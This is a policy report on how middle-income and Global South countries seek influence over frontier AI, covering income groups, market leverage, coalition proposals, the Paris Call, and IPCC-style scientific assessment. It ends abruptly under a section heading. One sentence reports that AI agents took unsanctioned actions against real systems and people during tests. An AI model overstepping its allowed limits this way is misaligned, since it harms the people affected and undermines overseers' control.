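# Middle-income countries in international AI governance and scientific assessment

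## Middle-income countries and their place in the AI economy

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts, noted in its *Preliminary Report*. Most other countries import these systems. Their governments have to decide whether to rely on them, and under what rules, usually without having seen how the developers trained or tested them. Middle-income countries, home to most of the world's people, are mostly in this position, and many now want a part in governing AI internationally. Much of what they propose depends on independent scientific assessment, in which experts give governments a structured judgement of what existing research shows.

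### The World Bank's income groups

"Middle-income" is a statistical term. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is what a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad, divided by their number. Its statisticians convert the result into US dollars by a procedure called the Atlas method, which smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates, and every July they adjust the dividing lines for inflation. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the lines that apply until the end of June 2027:

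| Group | GNI per person in 2025 (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Low income | 1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle income | 1,176 to 4,635 |
| Upper-middle income | 4,636 to 14,375 |
| High income | more than 14,375 |

A middle-income country is one in either of the two middle income groups. Income per person at the top of this range is about twelve times what it is at the bottom. The groups inform decisions about which countries can borrow on easier terms than the market offers and which receive development aid, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

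Countries change income groups for different reasons. Six moved up in July 2026. Viet Nam became an upper-middle-income country after its exports grew by more than 15% in both 2024 and 2025. Jordan made the same move largely because revised national accounts showed that its economy was nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. Togo left the low-income group chiefly because new census results cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised its measured income per head. The classification is a fair guide to average income, but Jordan's revision did not make its ministries any better able to inspect an AI model.

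### Global South, G77 and middle power

Three political labels overlap with the statistical category "middle-income". "Global South", the loosest, refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, and has no official list. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", meaning countries in roughly the same regions with a history of economic and racial marginalisation.

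The Group of 77 (G77), by contrast, is a membership group, which 77 developing countries founded in Geneva in 1964 to bargain together at the United Nations. It has kept its name while growing to 134 countries with 80% of the world's population, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). Countries can stay in the group after they become rich. Uruguay, which chairs it in 2026, has been a high-income country since 2012.

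Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that "middle power" comes from the study of diplomacy, where scholars have never agreed on a definition. Earlier writing on AI used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject wealth as the test because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7, the club of large rich democracies. They instead define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models.

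France and Canada are borderline cases under this definition. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but by outside estimates neither company had used enough computing power by 30 July 2026 to count as a frontier developer. Both countries therefore remain middle powers, though a single large training run could change either country's status.

### Six hard cases

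The table shows how the four labels apply to six countries. The last column applies the test that Schwab and colleagues propose, though the result for the smaller states is a matter of judgement.

| Country | Middle-income? | Global South? | G77? | AI middle power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes (lower-middle) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes (upper-middle) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes (upper-middle), just | Disputed | Negotiates with it | No |
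| Costa Rica | No (high) | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Barbados | No (high) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Singapore | No (high) | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

India and Brazil fit all four. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* places India in the lower-middle-income group and Brazil in the upper-middle-income group, and the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) lists both in the G77 negotiating group. But India is not a typical importer. Okolo and Raji single it out, after China, as a country building significant AI capabilities of its own.

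China is the hardest case because most general statements about middle-income countries and AI are false of it. Its income per person was $14,230 in the latest figures, $145 short of the high-income line, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*, so its middle-income status may not last long. Its place in the G77 is ambiguous. The UNFCCC includes it in the group, while the World Economic Forum describes it as less than a full member, and the bloc commonly speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". Either way, Chinese diplomats negotiate alongside developing countries and often claim to speak for them. But China also hosts frontier developers, so its government can regulate a model while a company is still building it, whereas Brazil and India have no such developer to regulate.

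Costa Rica moved into the World Bank's high-income group in the July 2025 update, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, but it still has no frontier AI laboratory. Singapore has been in the high-income group since the classification began, yet it belongs to the G77, and its regulators and diplomats are active enough on AI to make it a middle power.

Barbados has been in the high-income group since 2006, so a strict income test would exclude it from an account of middle-income countries. It belongs in one because its income is not enough to let it build frontier AI, it has little chance of staffing a large testing institute, and it negotiates with the countries that share those problems. It also helps bring countries together, and its capital, Bridgetown, is due to host an international summit on AI in November 2026. With fewer than 300,000 inhabitants, Barbados offers an AI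 company almost no market and so has little of the leverage that "middle power" implies, though its diplomatic role may give it more.

This report uses "middle-income" in the World Bank's sense, where income is relevant. "Global South" refers to the wider political group, including rich members such as Barbados. "G77" refers only to the bloc and the positions it negotiates. The report uses "middle power" when an argument also applies to richer states without a frontier developer, such as Canada.

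### Frontier AI and where it comes from

A general-purpose AI system can do many different tasks, from translation to programming, because its developer has trained it on very large amounts of text, images and code. Frontier AI refers to the most capable of these systems, which are improving quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95%, according to the UN Panel.

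Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on the amount of calculation used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, whose threshold Schwab and colleagues also use, sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Training on that scale requires large data centres full of specialised chips, known collectively as "compute". Okolo and Raji cite a projection that the cost of training a leading model will reach a billion dollars by 2027.

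The Panel gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so the thirteen models from the rest of the world should not all be counted as frontier models. The compute figures cover only the largest publicly known clusters, and they record where the machines are located, though their owners or users may be elsewhere.

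*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives the same shares for the United States and China and puts the European Union at 5%. If both estimates use the same underlying count, which seems likely because the numbers match, about 5% is left for all other countries, including Japan, India, Brazil, the Gulf states and all of Africa.

Money alone would not close this gap quickly. The Panel reports that a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML in Europe for the most advanced machines that print circuits onto chips, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA in the United States for designing them. A government that wants to build a large cluster needs these firms to sell to it and their home governments to allow the export.

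*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* concludes that mid-sized economies probably face insurmountable barriers to developing frontier AI independently. The Panel leaves open the possibility that coalitions of countries could do so by pooling their data, capital, chips, energy and skilled people. The two judgements are compatible, and neither suggests that a middle-income country has much chance of catching up alone.

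### Using systems that others built

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the Global South lags far behind the North, according to the Panel. For many people the first obstacle is internet access. Okolo and Raji quote figures showing that 37% of Africa's population is online, compared with 67% worldwide. The South also relies on AI systems from abroad. When a hospital in Nairobi or a tax office in Lima adopts a leading chatbot, the model behind it is almost certainly foreign and may well run in a foreign data centre. The United States has nearly half of the world's data centres.

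Some developers reduce this dependence by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine how the model behaves. A local company can download an open-weight model, adapt it to a regional language and keep sensitive data inside the country, and the developer cannot later revoke access. The Panel considers this a real advantage but notes that anyone who adapts the model can also weaken or remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot see or stop the misuse. The local company usually cannot reproduce the model from scratch because it lacks the training data and methods, and it still relies on the foreign developer's willingness to publish the next generation.

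The typical middle-income country is weakest at testing AI models. Developers design most safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some newer methods check a model's internal activity for warning signs, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the company grants unusually deep access. A government also needs specialists who can use that access. Many of the leading university programmes in AI are in the United States and the United Kingdom, Okolo and Raji write, and large companies in richer countries outbid local employers for the graduates, though they also list Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur, São Paulo and Lagos among the cities emerging as AI hubs. But a country can have many engineers building applications while its government employs hardly anyone who can examine a frontier model. Foreign tests are a poor substitute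 for local ones when a model's safeguards work less well in the local language.

The Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. This weakens the argument that poverty is what prevents countries from testing them. It also makes countries such as Canada and Singapore potential partners for middle-income governments, since they may want access to the same evidence for the same reasons. Wealthy states can build the expertise more easily, however. They can hire a team and rent computing power within a year or two if they decide to, while fewer than a third of developing countries have even a national AI strategy, according to UN trade and development figures that the Panel cites.

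### General Assembly resolutions and treaties

A government with no frontier AI developer on its territory cannot regulate one at the source, so much of the diplomacy takes place in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. One or more states draft a resolution, and diplomats then negotiate the wording, often for months and often under one or two ambassadors whom the Assembly's president has asked to broker a text. Most resolutions pass by consensus, without a vote. Otherwise, a resolution needs a simple majority of those voting for or against, or two-thirds on "important questions" such as peace and security or the UN budget. The G77 countries make up more than two-thirds of the Assembly, so they could win either kind of vote if they voted together.

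A General Assembly resolution of this sort is a recommendation to member states. It has political weight, but a government can ignore it without breaking the law. The effect is firmer inside the United Nations, because the Assembly can create bodies, appoint their members and fund them from the UN budget. It established the scientific Panel this way in 2025, through Resolution 79/325. The Panel can therefore publish, but the resolution could not oblige an AI company to give the Panel access to its models.

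A treaty creates legal duties only for the states that consent to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it. This process takes time, and a country whose cooperation matters most can stay out. The negotiations may also include few countries. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final, so if they join the convention, it will be on terms that others wrote.

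## Why countries without frontier AI claim a say, and what leverage they have

Governments that have no frontier developer to regulate at home want a place in international negotiations before the text is final. Their diplomats rarely set out the whole case in one speech, but it comes to four statements:

1. People who bear a serious risk have a claim to a say in it.
2. Advanced AI creates serious risks that cross borders.
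3. The forums in which governments discuss those risks leave most states out.
4. Governments should therefore widen those forums or create new ones.

A government can have a good claim to a say and still not get one. A claim is a reason others ought to listen, while leverage is anything a state can offer or withhold to make itself hard to ignore. Barbados, for example, has a fair claim but very little leverage.

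### Who bears the risk

Political theorists call the idea behind the first statement the all-affected principle. Taken literally, it covers too much. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, governments in Accra and Nairobi pay more to borrow, yet hardly anyone thinks Ghanaians should vote on American monetary policy. It is easier to defend a narrower version, in which people have a claim when someone else's decision exposes them to grave harm that they have not accepted and cannot avoid themselves. Frontier AI can fit that description. A hospital in Lima that refuses to buy a model with weak safeguards still cannot stop a criminal in another country from using that model to attack its network.

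A "say" can also range from receiving a warning about an incident to holding a veto. At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither measure would give Barbados a say in how an American company trains its models. The narrow principle supports such demands more firmly than it supports a veto, because giving every state a veto would let any one of them block a technology that might benefit people elsewhere.

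Schwab and colleagues point out that developers determine much of what a model can do when they train it, and that every application built on the model inherits those capabilities. In their example, whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the abuse can happen wherever people can access the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each described agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. These events show that an agent's actions can reach beyond its test, but they do not measure harm in middle-income countries.

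Even Leicht, the best-known critic of global AI governance for middle powers, accepts that AI's risks extend to countries that don't build frontier systems. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he expects misuse to hit middle powers early and hard, because their governments are slower to build defences and criminals see their richer populations as targets. He also argues that if AI displaces workers in the United States, the government there can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money, but a country that imports the same systems has little to tax.

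The cross-border argument supports giving foreign governments a say over general-purpose models and serious incidents, but not over most everyday uses of AI. When a ministry buys a poor tool for screening benefit claims and ignores the complaints, for example, the remedy is domestic law. Schwab and colleagues also note that, for many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is the more pressing half of the question.

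### Counting the excluded states

The most widely quoted count of which countries take part in international AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The report examined seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Only the seven G7 members had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none.

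The choice of initiatives affects the result. A G7 statement is closed to other countries by design, and the sample left out UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all UNESCO member states adopted. The sample did include the principles of the G20, a group of large economies that includes India, Brazil and Indonesia, so those three are not among the 118. The count is therefore strongest as evidence about small and poor states. The large middle-income countries have taken part in some forums, though seldom in the ones where rich countries first discussed frontier safety.

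UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a newer figure at Bridgetown, saying that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The figure makes more sense as a count of governments that had never before attended an international meeting devoted to AI. It is hard to take literally because every member state was free to join the General Assembly's 2025 talks on the resolution that created the Panel.

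Countries' absence from negotiations also affects which risks are discussed. Two of the four groups of risk in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, environmental damage and threats to African values, get less attention in European and OECD texts. Okolo and Raji connect the inclusion of environmental damage to Africa's experience of pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, mostly by companies from the Global North. The strategy treats electronic waste and data centres' demand for water as AI risks in their own right, and a negotiation without African states could easily omit both.

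But the Global Dialogue is open to every member state, so its creation has addressed part of the complaint. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* quotes one of its co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, calling it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. The remaining worry is that the decisions are made elsewhere. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that a few "tech oligarchs" were promoting a race without ethical limits that bypassed both the UN and its scientific panel, according to the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta.

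### Objections to wider forums

Many people who accept that importing countries have a claim still doubt that giving them more seats would help. Leicht argues that the UN can do nothing on an issue if a major power resists, and he sees no way the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Schwab and colleagues, who are more hopeful about middle powers, concede that these states cannot individually write treaties that bind frontier laboratories.

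This is a serious objection to any plan for limiting how companies train models, but it is weaker against other uses of a forum. Governments can agree on what a supplier must tell a foreign buyer, or who pays for damage abroad, without asking the United States or China to accept limits on development. Schwab and colleagues also report a forecast by Wilkinson and colleagues that serious global coordination will not happen until an AI crisis affects several countries, and will then be feasible only where governments have institutions to build on. If that forecast is right, a weak forum now has some value as preparation.

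Critics also say that wide membership slows decisions. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that a coalition in which everyone has a veto moves only as fast as its least ambitious member. Two declarations made in Paris suggest that wider agreements are also less detailed. In February 2025, 61 countries, including China and India, endorsed an appeal for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. In November 2026, a much smaller group of governments and companies signed a text with specific promises on testing and shutdown. The United States, the country that mattered most, signed neither. Speed also depends on voting rules as well as size, since the General Assembly can decide by majority, while a club of ten that insists on unanimity may get stuck.

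Some states may want a seat mainly for money, such as the global fund for AI capacity that Guterres has proposed. That motive is fairly harmless, since ministries need money to hire specialists who can use safety evidence. A wish to control speech is more troubling. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the other co-chair of the Global Dialogue, warned before it opened that AI could be used for propaganda and weaken democratic institutions. Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the Panel and a journalist whom the Philippine authorities have prosecuted, calls the integrity of information the core of the battle. Governments that jail their critics can use the same language to demand rules against "false" content.

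The all-affected principle is about people, but governments hold the seats, and some of them represent their people badly. That is a reason to keep scientific judgement away from diplomats and to include civil society, but it is a poor reason to exclude a country, which would leave its people with no voice at all. Rich states have mixed motives too. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the talks on AI safety and a month later launched an industrial initiative with the Dutch prime minister. The initiative's partners include the French developer Mistral AI.

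### Votes, talent, minerals, sites and evidence

The G77's majority in the General Assembly gives developing countries power over UN bodies but none over companies. Developing countries can also offer their votes and membership to great powers that want support for their own institutions. Indonesia and Pakistan were among the 29 founding signatories of the China-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *Vingt-neuf pays signent un accord* (2026). A state whose support both the United States and China want can ask for training places or computing power in return, but it may lose some independence.

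Talent gives governments limited leverage. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. Frontier companies depend on people from India and other middle-income countries, but these employees choose where to work, and their governments could withhold them only by restricting emigration. A country can make returning more attractive, but this takes years and builds expertise before it adds bargaining power.

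Minerals look like a more promising source of leverage, though a limited one. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, Indonesia most of its nickel, and Chile more copper than any other country. An export ban on any of these would hurt carmakers and builders of power grids long before it affected an AI laboratory, and the exporter would lose revenue immediately. A gallium shortage would affect chipmakers much sooner, but most gallium comes from China. Mineral wealth can also attract pressure. In the speech in which he demanded rules for AI, Lula also condemned "neocolonial" incursions in search of strategic resources.

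Leicht acknowledges that the chip supply chain gives some countries leverage, but that leverage belongs mostly to rich places such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. He thinks using it to stop AI development would be economically suicidal, though a country might try if it felt threatened enough.

Companies also need land, electricity and water for data centres. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Before construction, a company can make potential hosts compete, so a government that asks for too much may lose the project. Once the company has invested billions, the host has more leverage because it controls the permits and the electricity. It might use that leverage to obtain a reserved share of the computing capacity or a local testing facility.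 It gains little influence over AI models, which their owners can train elsewhere.

The last item on this list is evidence from deployment, some of which small and poor countries are better placed to collect than rich ones. Developers in California cannot easily find out how a model handles a medical question in Yoruba or a threat of suicide in Haitian Creole. A brief that the Panel released on the eve of the Bridgetown summit argued that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, across languages from Africa to the Caribbean, and that countries that test in their own languages can find the failures. A developer may want such results to improve its product, but may also fear them, since a published failure can put off buyers in other countries. A government can collect this evidence without Washington's permission, and needs only competent staff and ordinary access to the product.

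### What the Indian market is worth

Market access is the form of leverage that governments discuss most. The usual example is the European Union's data-protection law. Foreign companies rebuilt their systems to comply, then found it cheaper to keep a single standard everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Scholars disagree about whether AI rules will spread in the same way. Schwab and colleagues summarise one view, that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans, at little extra cost. On the opposing view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that adopts them for Europe also adopts them for users elsewhere.

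Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published usage figures by country in September 2025. India accounted for 7.2% of Claude use worldwide, second to the United States at 21.6%. Brazil accounted for 3.7%. The figures cover only one company and are more than a year old.

If every unit of use earns the developer the same revenue, leaving India would cost it 7.2% of its total revenue. If the developer trains only one model for all its markets, a change demanded by the Indian government would affect sales everywhere. The developer would then do better to leave India if the change reduced its worldwide revenue by more than 7.2%.

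The real threshold is probably lower, because Indian users tend to pay less. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering them a year of its cheapest paid plan for free. If *r* is the revenue from a unit of use in India relative to a unit elsewhere, India's share of total revenue is

0.072*r* / (0.072*r* + 0.928).

If *r* is one quarter, an assumption made only for illustration, the share is about 1.9%. A demand that cost the developer 2% of its worldwide revenue would then be enough to make it leave.

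A demand that applies only inside India, such as safety tests in Hindi and Tamil or a local office that must report incidents within a day, would cost the company nothing in other markets. The company gains by staying as long as complying costs less than its Indian profits. A large middle-income market therefore has considerable leverage over how companies deploy a model but little over how they build it. Joint action helps somewhat. India and Brazil together accounted for 10.9% of Claude use, which raises the threshold by half under the simpler assumption.

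A company that leaves India also gives up future growth, because India's share of Claude use was only about 27% of the level expected from its share of the working-age population. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South, and a company that wants those customers has a reason to be accommodating. But programming made up more than half of Claude use in India, so a withdrawal would hurt the country's software exporters within days, while the developer might barely notice for a quarter.

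Suppliers' home governments can also block sales abroad. In December 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. An importing country has little leverage when it threatens to refuse a product it already fears losing.

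### Proposals for coalitions, and Leicht's criticism

Countries whose markets are too small to give them leverage alone can combine them. The boldest plan for joint action comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations that want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They argue that a middle power can neither win a race to build such a system nor stop a superpower on its own. Allying with one superpower would be an irreversible gamble that the winner would respect its sovereignty afterwards. They conclude that most middle powers would do better to deter the attempt together. According to Leicht, the plan would have them threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, even when the target is an ally.

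Leicht calls the paper admirably honest about what it would take to change American development from outside, but he thinks its account shows why the strategy is flawed. The strategy offers no way to back out, and each member has a strong incentive to defect, for example by making its own deal with Washington. Dye (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from history in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, arguing that middle powers have lacked the shared ideology needed to hold a deeper coalition together.

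He also criticises milder plans. Europe's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and he expects any developer who finds a rule truly burdensome to get the US administration to push back. He argues that foreign regulation of technology worked best when mid-level officials negotiated it with little public attention, and that AI now attracts far too much attention for that. He also thinks the effort does damage, because American opponents can brand safety rules as a European import, and politicians in middle powers stop listening to advocates who ask them to use scarce national leverage on a global cause. He would prefer those advocates to work on defences against misuse and on protecting their own economies.

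Leicht's argument is persuasive about attempts to control development, and the Indian calculation supports it, but it is less convincing as advice to most middle-income countries. Leicht is writing for safety advocates in places with well-staffed ministries and established policy institutes, where governments can realistically choose between global governance and national strategy. A government with hardly any AI specialists cannot build defences against misuse without information about what the models can do. It will get much of that information from other countries or an international body, so joining a forum may be the least demanding part of its national strategy.

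Other proposals would have middle powers build something. The multinational blueprint, which was written with help from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, recommends that mid-sized economies pool compute, data and talent. Leicht thinks allied democracies should develop their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies were expected to spend on capital in 2026. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj admires Leicht's honesty about the price but worries that Leicht's argument becomes a case for doing nothing, because he dismisses anything less ambitious as self-deception.

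There are cheaper options. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and legal control matter more than price. Forethought advises them to prioritise factories, batteries, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI will make more valuable, over trying to catch up at the frontier. Chatham House describes another option, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. This may be the realistic default for a poor country, but it is close to the gamble that Conjecture and ControlAI warn against.

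Most middle-income countries could not afford to join the $500 billion project as paying partners. They would be customers of a French, Canadian or Japanese model instead of an American one. More suppliers would improve their bargaining position but would not give them more say in how the new supplier trains and tests its systems.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, some of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. First reports named six governments and ten companies. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, has nine of each:

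| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

Eight of the nine governments represent high-income countries. Sierra Leone, the only African signatory, is among the world's poorest countries. India, Brazil and Indonesia are not on the list. Two weeks later, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

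Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. This fits Leicht's prediction about Washington. It also shows that American developers will sometimes make promises to foreign governments that their own government has not made.

The companies promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to maintain ways to shut a model down, including during training. All the signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Governments promised to give whistleblowers a confidential channel. The repository could be the most useful part for a country with no testing institute, whose officials could read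 the results even if the country hadn't signed anything.

Under the Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already admits outside testers on its own terms may have to change very little. The Call sets no common limit on risk beyond which a company must stop, and the French safety group CeSIA told The Next Web that it lacks teeth.

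Macron argued in his message to Bridgetown that agreeing to the Call's voluntary principles should be a condition for access to markets. The European Union could plausibly impose that condition, and perhaps India could too. Sierra Leone could not do so alone, but it could copy a condition that companies had already accepted in a larger market. However, a company could meet the condition just by signing. To make it a real test, governments would have to decide which evaluations a model must pass, who may run them and what result keeps it off the market.

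Mottley's version is narrower and easier to write into a contract. She wants the buyer's power to end the service to be a condition of sale, and any government can request that when it buys an AI system. Her other demand, compensation for a hacked bank, would need laws in more than one country. The Paris signatories recognised that legal frameworks should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they set no deadline and named no court where a Barbadian bank could sue.

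## What independent scientific assessment is

The governments and companies behind the Paris Call agreed to publish test results in a public repository. Someone still has to judge what hundreds of results show together and how far a ministry in Accra or Lima can rely on them. Middle-income governments that are short of specialists want an international body of scientists to make these judgments.

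### Assessment, evaluation, verification and negotiation

A scientific assessment reviews existing studies rather than running new experiments. It judges how strong the evidence is on each question and identifies where specialists disagree. The assessment is independent if the people writing it reach their findings without instructions from a government, a company or whoever funds the work. Governments can still choose the questions, and may be able to avoid an unwelcome answer by choosing them carefully. The best-known assessments are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

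Model evaluation means testing an AI system directly. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave AI models apprentice-level hacking tasks. The models completed half of them, up from 10% in early 2024, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a commentary on the report of the same name.

Verification means checking whether a state or company keeps a commitment. The companies in Paris promised to maintain ways to shut a model down, and an inspector who watched their engineers shut one down would be verifying that promise.

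In a negotiation, governments bargain over what to do. The Reuters story *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Scientists could estimate the damage at each level of warming, but ministers had to weigh that damage against the cost of avoiding it.

People often expect one of these activities to serve the purpose of another. A health ministry that wants to know whether a particular chatbot is safe for its clinics needs an evaluation. The ministry can learn from an assessment how well such tests predict behaviour in real use, but only if someone has studied that. An assessment panel also cannot catch a company breaking its commitments unless governments give the panel inspectors and a right of entry, which would make it a different kind of body.

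### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Decision makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. To find out why, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice has to pass three tests:

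- Credibility: users believe that the information meets scientific standards.
- Relevance, which they call salience: it bears on a choice the users actually face, and arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: users think the process was fair and took account of their values and circumstances.

Doing well on two of the tests does not make up for failing the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s had scientific authority, but the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The IPCC had problems with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that it included few of their scientists and perspectives.

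The tests also conflict. Involving officials makes a report more likely to be relevant, because they help scientists ask useful questions, but it can also make the report less credible, because outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the answers. Inviting more countries makes the process fairer, but they may add so many questions that the report is of little use to the people who first asked for it.

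Each audience applies the tests for itself, so officials in Washington may trust a report that officials in Nairobi consider unfair. People who cannot check the science also judge it by who took part and which organisations backed it. Most governments cannot check the science on frontier AI, so the authors' nationalities and employers matter a great deal to them.

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article from the same research, claims only that advice is "more likely to be effective" when it does well on all three tests. The framework is better at explaining failures than predicting them, because Cash and colleagues do not say how much credibility or legitimacy is enough. Their cases also come from farming and the environment, where private companies control less of the evidence than they do in AI.

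### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, 195 of them, but scientists write its reports. The written procedures of the IPCC (2013) divide the work into five main steps:

1. Scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers, known as the Bureau, nominate experts for a meeting that drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, budget and schedule. They can argue over single terms at this stage. Some have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in an outline, according to De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*.
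2. Nomination. Governments and observer organisations propose authors. The officers of each working group choose from these names and can add scientists whose publications they know. A group of authors should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more.
3. Drafting. The authors, who are unpaid, summarise the published research. They use a standard vocabulary for uncertainty and must set out competing views that have serious scientific support.
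4. Review. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts have at least eight weeks for the second. Review editors check that the authors give every substantive comment proper consideration, as the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) explains. The IPCC later publishes the comments and the authors' replies.
5. Approval. Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until nobody objects. They only "accept" the much longer chapters, which means that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated each sentence.

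Approving an IPCC summary usually takes a week. If a few delegations dislike a sentence, they may settle it with the authors in a corner of the room. A bigger dispute goes to a separate group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, the delegates can record the disagreement in a footnote or delete the passage. De Pryck observes that delegates cannot normally rewrite a finding against the authors' wishes without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, though authors are under strong pressure to compromise.

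A full cycle takes six or seven years, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for the G77.

### What the biodiversity panel does differently

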